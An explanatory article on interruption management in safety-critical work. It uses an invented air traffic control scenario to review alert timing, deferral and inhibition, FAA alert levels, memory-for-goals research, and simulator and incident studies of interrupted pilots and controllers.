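# When an AI system should interrupt a human operator: interruption cost, task phase and deferred alerts in safety-critical work

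## What the decision is and the terms needed to discuss it

Interruption management is the part of human–computer interaction that deals with when and how a machine should take a person's attention away from what they are doing. It matters most in safety-critical work, such as flying an airliner, controlling air traffic or running a warship's combat system. In these jobs, software monitors for problems and raises alerts, which are signals meant to draw the operator's attention to a condition they may need to know about or act on. Alerts prevent accidents, but they also interrupt other work that may itself be preventing an accident. Designers must therefore decide what the software should do when it finds a problem while the operator is busy with a different one.

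### A controller with two problems

In an invented example, an en-route air traffic controller, who handles aircraft cruising between airports, sees two airliners at the same height on converging tracks. Controllers call this a conflict because the two will pass closer than the rules allow unless someone steps in. The controller tells one crew to descend and listens as the pilot repeats the new level. This "readback" lets the controller catch a misheard number. Halfway through the readback, an assistant program detects a second conflict, between two other aircraft on the far side of the screen. One of them needs a new instruction within sixty seconds.

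The timing is realistic. Ground-based "safety nets", which scan surveillance data for imminent danger, give up to two minutes' warning, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European body that modernises air traffic management. SESAR expects controllers to assess such an alert immediately.

The assistant could alert now, with a sound and a flashing label. The controller would then have almost the whole minute to act, but might stop listening and miss that the pilot has repeated the wrong level. Or the assistant could wait a few seconds for the readback to end. That would let the controller check the instruction for the first conflict but leave less time to resolve the second, and it relies on the readback ending when the software predicted.

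The system could also alert less intrusively, for example by silently changing the colour of the two aircraft labels, but the controller may not look there. Some designs make the signal stronger over time. *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) describes Oberg and Notkin's 1992 program editor, which marked each coding error in a colour that deepened as the error aged, and deepened faster for important errors.

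Staying silent makes sense if the controller has already seen the second conflict and has a plan for it. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) distinguishes the value of an alert from the value of the information in it, because even valuable information can distract someone from a more important task.

Finally, the assistant might act itself, where the rules allow. Controllers' current aids only detect conflicts, according to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, which describes the next system planned for its Maastricht control centre. Slides on EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS* show instructions going to aircraft by data link, with a check on the ground against data the aircraft send back. The stated purpose is to take routine work off controllers so that they can concentrate on complex problems. Such automation would make the sixty-second deadline less pressing, but the controller would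 still need to know that an aircraft has changed course, so the assistant would still have to choose when to tell them.

### What each choice costs

An interruption is an event that makes the operator suspend one task to attend to another. Some alerts cause interruptions, but a colleague's question can interrupt without an alert, and an alert that nobody notices does not interrupt. In the 2002 article with McFarlane, Latorella calls failing to notice an alert "oblivious dismissal".

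Interruption cost is the expected harm to the current task from alerting at a given moment, through delay, error or lost awareness. "Expected" means that each possible harm is weighted by its probability. The harm need not be purely mental, because a visual alert can also cover up something the user needs to see, as Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) point out in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*. Delay cost is the expected harm from the operator learning of a condition later than they could have.

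In the controller's case, the two costs change at different rates. Interruption cost is high during the readback and drops when it ends. Delay cost is small for the first few seconds, then rises steeply as the time left approaches the time the controller needs to look, decide and speak. A short wait therefore looks attractive here, but it would look much worse if the second conflict were twenty seconds away or if the controller were about to start a long exchange with another crew. Horvitz and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a formula, under which a system alerts when the benefit of telling the user now exceeds the cost of interrupting.

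The software cannot observe interruption cost directly, so it has to estimate it from what the operator seems to be doing. One clue is the task phase, the stage the operator has reached in a task or procedure. The controller's phases might be spotting the conflict, choosing a solution, giving the instruction and checking the readback. Miyata and Norman argued in 1986 that people find interruptions less disruptive in some phases than in others, and *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, cites two later studies that confirmed this. The end of the readback is a breakpoint, a boundary between two steps of a task, where the operator has little to hold in memory.

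Workload is how much of the operator's mental capacity the current tasks demand. It can vary while the phase stays the same. A controller who has capacity to spare when checking a readback with four aircraft in the sector may have none when doing the same check with twenty.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Both alerting and waiting can damage it. A badly timed alert can make the controller lose track of the first conflict, while a held alert leaves them with a false picture of the second. A system designed to account only for the damage from alerting will tend to hold alerts too long.

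False alarms and nuisance alerts also affect the decision. A false alarm is an alert for a condition that is absent. A nuisance alert is technically correct but useless to the operator, such as a conflict alert about two aircraft that the controller has just separated. Both impose an interruption cost and bring no benefit, and operators who have heard many of them may later ignore an alert that matters.

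### Holding an alert and blocking an alert

Deferral means delaying an alert. Inhibition means blocking an alert while a set condition holds, such as a phase of flight. Deferral and inhibition fail in different ways, although people tend not to distinguish them in everyday speech.

Suppose the assistant defers the alert for the second conflict until the readback ends. If it misjudges the moment, the alert comes late. Suppose instead that its designers had inhibited all new conflict alerts while the controller is resolving one. If the first conflict is still open when the minute runs out, the controller never gets the second alert. Inhibition suits cases where designers can say in advance that an alert would be useless or dangerous for as long as the condition lasts. The controller's case is different because a second conflict matters just as much while the first remains open.

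The usual safeguard on deferral is a maximum waiting time, after which the system gives the alert even if the operator is still busy. This is called bounded deferral. According to *Intelligent Notification Systems*, Horvitz and co-workers coined the term, and in their version users set the limit. In the controller's case, the limit would have to depend on the deadline. If the controller needs twenty seconds to look, decide and speak, the assistant can hold the alert for forty seconds at most, and a careful designer would allow much less.

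Aircraft already use both techniques. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the main US reference, is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) advice to makers of large aircraft on how to meet its alerting rules. It recommends inhibiting an alert where it could cause a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting them to respond. It also recommends a limited form of deferral, in which one sound alert finishes before the next begins unless the wait would delay the crew's response to something more urgent. The FAA distinguishes inhibition from clearing or suppressing an alert already on display, because the crew have had a chance to see a displayed alert.

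### Warnings, cautions and advisories

How long an alert can wait depends first on how urgent it is. US rules require every flight-deck alert to fall into one of three categories, which the FAA defines by how soon the crew must know and how soon they must respond.

| Level | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
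| Caution | Immediately | Later than for a warning | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | No immediate need | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, typically sight and hearing. Advisories normally use one sense, and appear where the crew periodically look. The FAA ranks time-critical warnings, such as those for windshear (a sudden change of wind) or approaching terrain, above ordinary warnings. Each has its own voice message or tone, so the crew can tell what is wrong without checking another display.

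Read strictly, the table allows only advisories to be deferred. The crew can respond to a caution later, but they must be told about it immediately. The FAA wrote these categories for cockpits, not control rooms, but under them the second conflict would be at least a caution, so the assistant should interrupt the readback. Anyone arguing for waiting has to claim that a few seconds' delay still counts as "immediately" when it spares the operator an error. Whether that is true depends on the task and the length of the delay, and can only be settled with evidence.

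The FAA notes that some alerts may also need to move to a higher level in certain phases of flight.

### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

The design of an interruption includes both its timing and who or what controls that timing. McFarlane and Latorella classify interruptions by who has this control. Their example is a person who supervises a robotic driver while chatting with a passenger.

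- Immediate: the robot breaks into the conversation whenever it needs to and insists on an answer at once.
- Negotiated: the robot announces that it needs attention, and the person chooses when to deal with it.
- Mediated: the robot sends its request to the person's handheld digital assistant, which works out when and how to let it through.
- Scheduled: the robot may speak only at prearranged times, such as once every fifteen minutes.

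A scheduled interruption would suit a notice to the controller about next week's software update, but it is useless for an alert with a one-minute deadline. An assistant that holds the alert about the second conflict until the readback ends is mediating the interruption. If it only changes the label colour and lets the controller decide when to respond, it is negotiating.

In McFarlane's experiment, negotiation gave the best performance except where small differences in timing were critical, when immediate interruption was best. But negotiating also takes effort. McFarlane and Latorella describe a 1995 test by Katz of two telephone call-waiting designs. One cut into the conversation for about a second to give the new caller's details. The other beeped and let the user press a button to hear them. Three times as many people preferred the automatic version, and they found the one that gave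 them control much more disruptive.

Mediation has a different drawback when software does it, because the operator takes on the extra job of supervising the mediator. McFarlane and Latorella warn that a poor software mediator can disrupt more than the interruptions it handles. People mediated interruptions long before computers. When the US president speaks away from Washington, for example, a colleague of the announcer takes last-minute changes from the aides and passes them on in a controlled way. This works because the announcer trusts the colleague.

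### Where the question came from

The problem of when to interrupt an operator began with too many alarms. Researchers had documented excessive alarms on flight decks by 1977, and the US Navy had the same problem on ships with the Aegis combat system. In a 1996 exercise, the Aegis operators who keep track of which radar contacts are friendly received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average. About nine in ten were informational and took 5 to 10 seconds each to handle; the rest took 30 to 60. The average alert therefore took between 7.5 and 15 seconds, so at the upper end the operators could never catch up. Designers had little guidance. A 1984 set of 93 interface guidelines included the advice to "Interrupt with Care" but didn't explain how. In the late 1990s, Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research treated interruption as a problem in decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under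 uncertainty. They applied it mainly to email, though Horvitz had already used the same idea of a cost of delayed action in emergency medicine and aerospace. The question later arose for AI assistants, and Microsoft now advises designers of AI systems to time actions and interruptions to the user's current task and surroundings.

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that the FAA began limited use of SMART, one of the newest AI tools in US air traffic management, around Washington, D.C., in September 2026. SMART combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion hours or days ahead, a much longer timescale than that of controllers, who work minute by minute. With that much notice, a recommendation can wait until the person who needs it is free. SMART does not control aircraft, and FAA staff must review its recommendations.

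## How an interruption disrupts the task it breaks into

Suppose the assistant program alerts the controller halfway through the readback. The controller notices the sound, stops listening to the pilot, deals with the second conflict and then returns to the first. Psychologists have studied this sequence mostly by interrupting students during puzzles and keyboard tasks, where they can time each stage precisely. Their experiments explain fairly well why a few seconds away from a task can make people lose their place in it, but are a much weaker guide to how dangerous that is in a control room.

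### From the alert to the first step back

An alert can come some time before the interruption it causes. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, give the example of a phone call, where the ringing is the alert and the conversation is the interruption. The interruption lag is the time between the start of the ringing and the start of the conversation. Someone whose phone rings during a meeting can use this lag to finish a sentence or agree when to continue. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and the first action back on the original task.

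Something can go wrong at every stage of an interruption. The controller may miss the alert and hear the full readback but leave the second conflict unattended. If they turn to the alert at once, they have no time to memorise what they were doing. While they work on the second conflict, their memory of the first fades. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, note that people often forget to resume an interrupted task, and that when they do resume it they are typically slower and make more errors. The controller also can't resume a readback where they left it, because the pilot keeps talking. They must ask the pilot to repeat it or rely on a half-heard number.

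Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that people make when they return to an interrupted task. A sequence error is doing the wrong step, usually by skipping or repeating one, while a nonsequence error is doing the right step incorrectly. Interruptions mainly cause sequence errors, and even very short interruptions can cause them. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) taught 300 students a repeating cycle of seven small judgements about a letter and a digit on a screen, such as whether the letter came near the start of the alphabet. Each judgement had its own letter, and together the letters spelled UNRAVEL, so the students knew the order. About every six steps, the display changed and the student had to type a few characters before continuing.

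Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average and tripled the rate of sequence errors on the next step. Typing two took 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the main task, and doubled the rate of these errors. The students made no more mistakes in the judgements themselves, and their performance was back to normal by the second step after the interruption. So the interruption had made them lose their place in the sequence, but had not made them generally less attentive.

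### How a suspended goal fades

The most common explanation is Altmann and Trafton's memory-for-goals model. In this model, a goal is a mental representation of an intention to do something, such as "check the level in the readback". Each goal has a level of activation, which is roughly how readily it comes to mind, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. Old goals stay partly active after people finish with them and compete with the current one. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. Activation also fluctuates at random, so a goal only just above the interference level will sometimes be less active than a competitor.

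The model gives activation as

m = ln(n / √T)

where m is the activation, n is how many times the person has called the goal to mind and T is the time since they formed it. Altmann and Trafton assume that people can call a goal to mind about ten times a second. A controller who concentrates on a goal for one second therefore brings it to an activation of ln 10, or about 2.3. If they then stop thinking about it, activation falls to 1.6 when the goal is 4 seconds old, 0.9 at 16 seconds and 0.2 at 64 seconds. Each fourfold increase in age takes off the same amount, so the first three seconds away do as much damage as the next twelve. This is one reason a very short interruption can matter.

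Strengthening a goal in memory now makes it interfere more with later goals, so concentrating harder on every goal doesn't solve the problem. In the puzzle data that Altmann and Trafton used, a new goal arose about every seven seconds, and in the model it was best to spend one to two seconds strengthening each one. An alert that takes over the screen immediately may not give the operator that much time.

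In the model, once newer goals have overtaken a suspended one, a person can reliably return to it only through a cue. The cue can be an object on the screen or a thought, but the person must link it to the goal before leaving the task and notice it again on returning. For the controller, it might be the label of the aircraft that was reading back its instruction. If the alert covers that label, or the display has rearranged itself in the meantime, the controller loses the cue.

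This makes the interruption lag valuable, since it is the last chance to form the link. Altmann and Trafton suggest training operators to respond to an alert by finding a cue and linking it to the task they are about to leave. The idea is sensible, but in an early experiment by Miller, cited in *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004), training people to rehearse before an interruption made them perform worse on a complex task.

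Altmann and Trafton tested their model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and argued that it also applied to interruptions. Later experiments have mostly supported this. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people partway through a similar puzzle and found that those who were away longer took more time to recover their goal. People also took longer after a more complex interruption, which time away alone can't explain. One likely reason is that a demanding interruption leaves no room for rehearsal. Piątkowski, Beaman and colleagues (2024) report in *Forgetting during interruptions* that 83% of participants in an earlier UNRAVEL study said they had rehearsed their place while away.

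A newer version of the model also accounts for the kinds of mistakes people make. As Piątkowski and colleagues describe it, a person remembers the last step they did and uses their knowledge of the sequence to work out the next one. If the memory of the last step fades, they may retrieve the step before it and so repeat a step. If the next step no longer comes to mind more readily than the one after it, they may skip it. Repeating a step was the most common sequence error in the UNRAVEL data, followed by skipping one.

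### Fading or suppression

Another possibility is that the mind suppresses the old task to start the new one, and has to undo the suppression before it can return. Psychologists call this inhibition, which is unrelated to inhibiting an alert. The idea is plausible because people switching among three simple tasks are usually slower to return to a task they recently left (A, B, A) than to one they left longer ago (C, B, A). The standard explanation is that they suppressed A to do B, and the suppression hasn't worn off.

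How a designer can help depends on which of the two accounts is right. If the old goal only fades, shorter interruptions and good reminders should reduce the disruption. If the mind suppresses the goal at the moment of switching, even a very short interruption would seriously disrupt the task, and a longer one might disrupt it less because the suppression would have time to wear off.

Hirsch and colleagues tested the suppression account in three online experiments and analysed 48 people in each. Participants judged digits in a fixed order, by colour, by size or by whether they were odd or even. Sometimes a different judgement interrupted them before the third step. In half the sequences, the third step repeated the judgement they had made just before the interruption, and in the rest it was a new one. Suppression should have made the repeated judgement slower. Instead it was faster than the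 new one, by 138, 159 and 201 milliseconds in the three experiments. (The average cost of resuming, compared with doing the same step without an interruption, was 76, 69 and 229 milliseconds.)

The researchers designed the second and third experiments to make suppression easier to detect. In the second, they used the same two keys for every judgement, because suppression tends to appear when tasks are easy to confuse. In the third, they included three different judgements in every sequence, so that the sequences with a repeat weren't easier to remember.

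These results favour the memory-for-goals model, in which what the person was just doing stays partly active and comes back quickly, but they don't rule out suppression. Suppression might act on the task as a whole rather than on single steps. Hirsch and colleagues also point out that their uninterrupted sequences included immediate repeats, a condition in which earlier work had found only weak signs of suppression. For now, fading is still the more reasonable assumption for a designer choosing between the two accounts.

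### Which moment in the task

If an interruption makes people lose their place in a task, it should do less harm when they have little to keep track of. Adamczyk and Bailey tested this with office work. They first asked 25 people to watch screen recordings of three tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be between the steps that most viewers agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of steps that viewers divided up differently. They then interrupted 16 participants who were editing a document, summarising a video clip or searching the web. During each interruption, a news paragraph filled the screen and the participant had to choose a headline for it.

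Participants rated their annoyance 56% higher, their frustration 49% higher and their sense of time pressure 55% higher when interrupted at the predicted worst moments than at the best ones. But timing had no significant effect on the resumption lag or on how long the tasks took. The logs recorded events only to the nearest second, so they could have missed smaller differences. In the video task, the worst moment was also bad because the pop-up covered the clip that people were trying to watch. The study is good evidence that people dislike badly timed interruptions, but it doesn't show that they work worse after them.

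Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, measured the effect on performance more finely. Participants made six judgements about digits in a set order, and sometimes had to classify letters for two or four seconds before the second, third or fourth judgement. The researchers compared the judgement after each interruption with the same judgement in an uninterrupted run.

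| Interruption came before | Extra time on the next judgement |
|---|---|
| Second judgement | 485 milliseconds |
| Third judgement | 639 milliseconds |
| Fourth judgement | 515 milliseconds |

The participants seem to have grouped the six judgements into two sets of three. Even without an interruption, they slowed down at the fourth, as if loading the next set. An interruption before the third judgement therefore broke into a set they had almost finished, while one before the fourth fell between sets. Hirsch and colleagues had expected the gap between sets to be the best moment to interrupt. Interrupting there was better than interrupting before the third judgement, but not significantly different from interrupting before the second.

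This pattern is hard to explain with the simplest version of memory for goals. On that account, each completed step leaves another competing trace in memory, so the cost should have kept rising from the second judgement to the fourth. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that people also remember completed sets, and "I have finished the first half" is easy to recall. Alternatively, people may work out their place from scratch when they return, which is quicker if they only need to know which half they are in.

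For alerts, the errors matter more than the delays. Sequence errors rose from 1.5% in uninterrupted runs to 7.3% after an interruption. Interrupting at the best moment rather than the worst saved about 150 milliseconds but did not significantly reduce these errors. The experiment had only enough participants to detect large effects, so it could have missed a modest reduction in errors.

Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, found a clearer benefit in a more natural task. Students planned a trip by choosing a rental car, an itinerary and a restaurant. Powers interrupted them either at coarse breakpoints, between major parts of the task, or at fine breakpoints, between small steps within a part. Students took longer to resume and reported more workload and frustration after interruptions at fine breakpoints. Interruptions at coarse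 breakpoints had about the same effect as no interruption. Whether students were interrupted once or three times made no difference.

All the interruptions in these last two experiments came at a breakpoint of some kind, so waiting for just any gap isn't enough. The controller might pause briefly during the readback, between the aircraft's call sign and its new level, but that is a poor time to interrupt. The end of the readback is better, and the end of the whole conflict would be better still, though it may be minutes away. A system that defers alerts must be designed to wait for a breakpoint of a particular size, which can be hard to detect automatically.

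Designers can also build breakpoints into a procedure. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, Radović and Manzey (2019) taught people an eight-step procedure using the acronym WORTKLAU, which joins the German words for "word" and "theft", and interrupted them for 6 or 30 seconds. Adding a hyphen, as in WORT-KLAU, made interruptions at the boundary between the words less harmful. Pilots have to carry out some emergency steps from memory, and a visible break in the middle of such a list might help in the same way.

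### When the task moves on without the operator

In the experiments so far, the original task mostly stood still while people were away, but air traffic keeps moving. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, Labonté and Vachon (2021) asked 110 people to follow five red dots among seven black ones as they all drifted around a screen. In some trials, arithmetic problems then covered the screen for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving out of sight. When the dots reappeared, they were all black and had stopped, and participants had to pick out the five that had been red.

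Participants picked fewer correct dots after each increase in duration and took longer to make their first choice. After 30 seconds, they found an average of 2.53 of the five dots, compared with 2.08 expected from guessing. The dots moved slowly, each travelling between 3 and 7.5 times its own width in that time.

Labonté and Vachon found that both memory and visual search mattered after such an interruption. According to one theory of multitasking, memory should be of little use then, because the remembered picture is out of date and people must rebuild it by looking. But people with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind despite distraction, identified more dots after interruptions of every length. People who were quicker at visual search resumed faster after interruptions of 15 and 30 seconds.

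The dot task is harder than monitoring a radar screen in one respect, because aircraft there are labelled and a controller who looks back can tell which is which. But the labels don't show what the controller had planned for each aircraft, or which pilot had yet to confirm an instruction. The controller has to remember these things or find them out again.

Other findings on duration are less consistent. Hirsch and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between interruptions of two and four seconds. They suggest that some earlier studies missed an effect of duration because even the shorter interruptions in those studies lasted 30 seconds, by which time most of the fading is over. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017), from Sandia National Laboratories, tested interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes. These affected reading, visual search and monitoring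 by different amounts, and in the monitoring task the effect didn't grow in proportion to the duration. An interruption length that is safe in one job may therefore not be safe in another. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, found that interruption also reduced situation awareness among 44 new air traffic control graduates.

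### When interruptions do little harm

Some interruptions disrupt a task very little. Powers's students coped well with those that fell between major parts of their task. People also cope well when they have little to keep track of. In Hirsch and colleagues' 2023 experiments, which used sequences of only three or four steps, interruptions slowed people down but did not significantly increase their errors. The researchers suggest that keeping one's place may have been somewhat less demanding than in studies with longer sequences, such as the seven steps of UNRAVEL.

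An interruption also does less harm if it has something in common with the task it interrupts. Piątkowski and colleagues tested this with a Polish version of UNRAVEL. Participants made fewer errors on returning if the interrupting task had used the letter of the step they had just finished than if it had used a random letter from the sequence. An alert about an aircraft that the controller is already handling might likewise be less disruptive than one about an aircraft across the screen, although the experiment did not test a task this realistic.

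A slower return to the task doesn't always lead to a worse result. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports an experiment that interrupted people while they gathered information to make a choice. They gathered it the same way afterwards and chose no worse overall. They seem to have remembered part of what they had seen before the interruption and added to it.

### From laboratory delays to operational risk

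Most of the delays in these experiments were well under a second. The controller has sixty seconds to deal with the second conflict, so saving 150 milliseconds on the return to the first makes almost no difference and would not justify holding an urgent alert for ten seconds. The safety argument for waiting therefore depends on preventing errors, and there is little laboratory evidence on how the timing of an interruption affects them.

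The error rates don't transfer directly either. A controller has years of practice, colleagues nearby and procedures, such as the readback, meant to catch mistakes. The students had none of these, so a rate of 7.3% in the laboratory may greatly overstate the risk at work. In other ways the experiments understate the harm. A student who skipped a step in the UNRAVEL task carried on from the new position and the mistake counted once, whereas a pilot who skips a step in a checklist may take off with the aircraft wrongly set up. The students also knew that interruptions were coming. Three quarters of the experimental runs in the 2025 study contained one, so they had good reason to rehearse their place. An operator who gets one serious alert a month is unlikely to be so well prepared.

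Most of the interruptions also began without warning, by replacing whatever was on the screen, so there was almost no interruption lag. Real alerts often leave the operator a moment to finish a sentence or note where they are. An alert that gives the controller two or three seconds before it requires an answer might prevent more errors than one held until the perfect breakpoint. The timing experiments can't show whether it would, because they varied when the interruption came but not how much notice people had.

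## What studies of pilots and air traffic controllers found

In simulators, airline crews nearly always return to an interrupted task and rarely skip a step. Most of the problems in incident reports come from having to watch the aircraft while doing something else, a job that the laboratory puzzles did not include.

### Voice and text instructions during an approach

In *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance*, Latorella had fourteen working airline pilots fly approaches in a simulator resembling a Boeing 737. Shortly before descending, they spent about three minutes on a set procedure that included listening to a 45-second recording about airport conditions, noting three items from it, and reading a list of faulty equipment from a page of the flight computer.

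An instruction from air traffic control interrupted pilots while they were either listening or reading. The instruction was to enter an approach into the flight computer, and it came either as a recorded voice or as text over a data link, with a brief sound to announce it. Latorella recorded each combination of task and format 28 times, twice per pilot. The figures below are averages per interruption.

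| Interrupted task | Form of instruction | Seconds to acknowledge it | Further seconds before acting on it | Errors in the interrupted procedure | Errors in carrying out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Voice | 11.9 | 12.0 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Listening | Text | 14.7 | 23.7 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Reading | Voice | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Reading | Text | 9.9 | 11.0 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

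When speech interrupted a listening task, it led to about one error in the procedure each time. Latorella describes this as three times as many errors as in any other combination of task and interruption, although going by the averages it is about two and a half times the next worst. Some of the errors may have little to do with memory, because it is hard to follow two voices at once. A controller who hears a spoken alert during a readback has the same difficulty.

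Pilots who received an instruction as text could finish listening first. They acknowledged the instruction, then waited almost 24 seconds before acting on it, in effect deferring it themselves. This protected the procedure but could mislead a controller who takes an acknowledgement to mean that the aircraft is about to comply. When a spoken instruction interrupted reading, pilots made the most errors in carrying it out, perhaps because they couldn't look at the instruction again.

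The experiment was small, and Latorella counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it up to one time in ten, rather than the usual one in twenty. The difference in procedure errors easily meets the stricter standard, but the slower acknowledgement during listening narrowly misses it. The pilots varied enormously in how quickly they responded, though much less in how many errors they made.

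These studies all compare one interruption with another, so they show which combination is worse but not how much harm interruptions do overall. Latorella (1999), in *Investigating Interruptions*, a longer account of research with fourteen airline pilots, calls the general effects of interruptions "extremely robust". The effects also depended on how deep in the task the interruption came and how closely the interrupted steps belonged together. Similarity of meaning between the two tasks made no difference, whereas similarity did matter in the later Polish experiment, where the tasks shared letters. However, Latorella's interruptions were instructions that the pilots had to obey, and pilots may treat an alert about a danger quite differently.

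### Phone calls and hidden faces at the radar screen

The 2024 experiments on air traffic control graduates also compared sight and sound, and partly found the opposite. In the first, Zhou and colleagues asked 44 men with an average age of 23 to guide five simulated aircraft to a landing. Half of them received a phone call as the third aircraft lined up to land, and spent about 15 seconds taking a message and passing it on. The other half took the same call, apparently after the last aircraft had landed.

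Afterwards, the participants rated their own situation awareness. The interrupted group averaged 73.2 and the other group 86.4, a difference of about one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 1.01), which is large by the usual conventions. But it is less clear what the scores mean. The formula was

situation awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

so someone who found the session more demanding got a lower score even if they understood the traffic equally well. Part of the drop may simply reflect the fact that answering a phone is extra work. The researchers avoided the main alternative, freezing the simulation to ask questions, because the freeze can itself disrupt the task.

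The second experiment used 80 more graduates, with 20 in each of four groups. The main task was either the radar simulation or a simulated radio conversation with a pilot. The interruption was either the phone call or a 15-second search for faces hidden in a drawing of a tree.

The graduates who had to leave the radar screen to look for faces had by far the lowest average score, 50.3. Those interrupted by a phone call during a radio conversation averaged 66.5. Scores were higher in the mixed combinations, averaging 72.3 for a phone call during the radar task and 74.5 for the drawing during the radio conversation. The interaction between the two factors was large (η² = 0.33). There was no uninterrupted group this time, so some of the difference between radar and radio might have existed without the interruptions.

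Both Zhou's graduates and Latorella's pilots coped badly when one sound interrupted another. When one visual task interrupted another, the graduates did worst, but the pilots made the fewest errors. The most likely reason is that the pilots' status page and text message stayed in place, while the graduates' aircraft kept moving as they searched the drawing. If so, a visual alert may be fairly safe for someone reading a fixed page, but risky for someone following traffic if it draws their eyes away from the radar picture.

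An interrupted controller may also forget something they had meant to do later. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Wilson and others in which people doing simulated air traffic control were prone to such forgetting. Yet the title of a 2020 paper by the same group describes this kind of memory as "robust to interruptions but impaired by retention interval", meaning the time between forming an intention and acting on it. On that evidence, having to wait may be a bigger problem than being interrupted during the wait.

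### How airline crews coped in training

Damos (1998), in *The Effect of Interruptions on Part 121 Air Carrier Operations*, used videos of eleven crews from three airlines to study what happened over whole simulated flights, rather than choosing when to interrupt the crews and what with, as experimenters do. The crews were training in full-motion simulators and had to deal with a fuel problem, a seriously ill passenger or an unexplained smell. Damos found 324 events that could have interrupted them, of which 275 were calls from air traffic control.

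Crews often carried on with what they were doing when a call came. Calls interrupted the captain's activity 31% of the time and the first officer's 40% of the time. First officers usually handled the radio, which may explain the difference. None of the 48 calls that came while a captain was flying by hand interrupted the flying.

Calls interrupted first officers much more often while they were programming the flight computer (26 of 32 cases) than during routine jobs such as setting the altimeter (12 of 26). They typically got back to programming within 14 seconds, including the time they spent on the call, but one pilot took 18 minutes. Damos warns that a pilot could easily return and enter the wrong number, because controllers' calls are full of numbers in much the same format as those the pilot is typing.

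Interruptions caused few checklist errors. No pilot skipped a step after an interruption, but two captains repeated the last step they had done. This was also the most common sequence error in the UNRAVEL experiment. One first officer never finished the before-landing checklist because, by the time he had dealt with the interruption, he had fallen too far behind the aircraft's progress.

This result is only weakly reassuring, because there were just 21 interrupted checklists, even counting each pilot separately. If pilots skipped a step after one interruption in ten, a run of 21 without a skip would still happen about one time in nine. The evidence is weaker still because the two pilots were often working through the same checklist. The cameras also couldn't pick up what was on the displays, so wrong entries in the flight computer could easily have gone unnoticed. Only one of the 324 events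 was a warning signal, so the study is really about radio calls.

### Why incident reports look worse

A later study of real flights, *The Effect of Interruptions on Flight Crew Performance* (Damos and Tabachnick, 2001), found much worse results. Damos and Tabachnick searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incidents that pilots and others report voluntarily, for words such as "interrupted" and "distraction". They read 653 reports and kept 172 in which an unexpected event had clearly made a pilot stop a task.

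Half of these incidents ended with the aircraft at the wrong altitude. Checklists accounted for 21 of the 53 errors that the pilots described, and in 12 of those the crew had skipped a step. One skipped step led to a takeoff without flaps, which airline pilots rated 4.9 out of 5 for the likelihood of serious consequences. Two other skipped steps left the cabin unpressurised.

Automatic warnings and collision-avoidance alerts accounted for 40 of the 171 interruptions that the researchers could identify. Where the report gave enough detail to tell, 6 of 26 alerts were false alarms. Damos and Tabachnick do not blame crews for every bad outcome. Pilots who drift off their altitude while searching for an aircraft that might hit them may well have their priorities right.

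The crews Damos studied skipped no steps after an interruption, while the crews in the incident reports skipped twelve steps. Both findings can be true, because a crew that handles an interruption well and lands normally has nothing to report, so the database contains almost only interruptions that went wrong.

Incident reports also capture some failures more often than others. Pilots who report an incident can gain some immunity from penalties, so they have more reason to report an error that a controller could see on radar, such as flying at the wrong altitude, than one that a controller may not see, such as forgetting a checklist. The large share of altitude errors therefore doesn't show that they are the usual result of an interruption.

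Of the 172 interruptions, 107 came during climb or descent, one during takeoff and none during landing. These counts don't show the safest time to interrupt either, because crews may get far more calls while climbing and descending, and people may avoid interrupting them during takeoff. Comparing the risks would require a count of all the interruptions in each phase, including the harmless ones. Observers riding in the cockpit on ordinary flights could make this count, and Damos and Tabachnick did collect observations of that kind for a separate report.

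Damos noticed that many simulator instructors hold back radio calls and other distractions until the crew has finished a checklist, so pilots practise with better-timed interruptions than they will get in service. Damos and Tabachnick recommend that instructors deliberately interrupt checklists, and that a pilot who has been interrupted start the checklist again from the beginning.

### Crews absorbed in one task

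Interruptions most often disrupted monitoring, in 110 of the 163 reports that named the interrupted activity. In *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt (1998) analysed 107 reports from the same database about crews who had neglected one task while doing another. In 69% of cases, the neglected task was monitoring either the aircraft or the other pilot. They also reviewed accidents attributed to crew error and concluded that nearly half involved lapses of attention linked to interruption, distraction or preoccupation with one task.

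The distraction was often the crew's own conversation. Communication played a part in 68 of the 107 incidents, most commonly a discussion between the pilots or with a flight attendant. Most of these discussions were about the flight, but many could have waited. Dismukes and colleagues explain that conversation takes more attention than people expect, because each person has to interpret what the other says, prepare an answer and remember it until their turn to speak.

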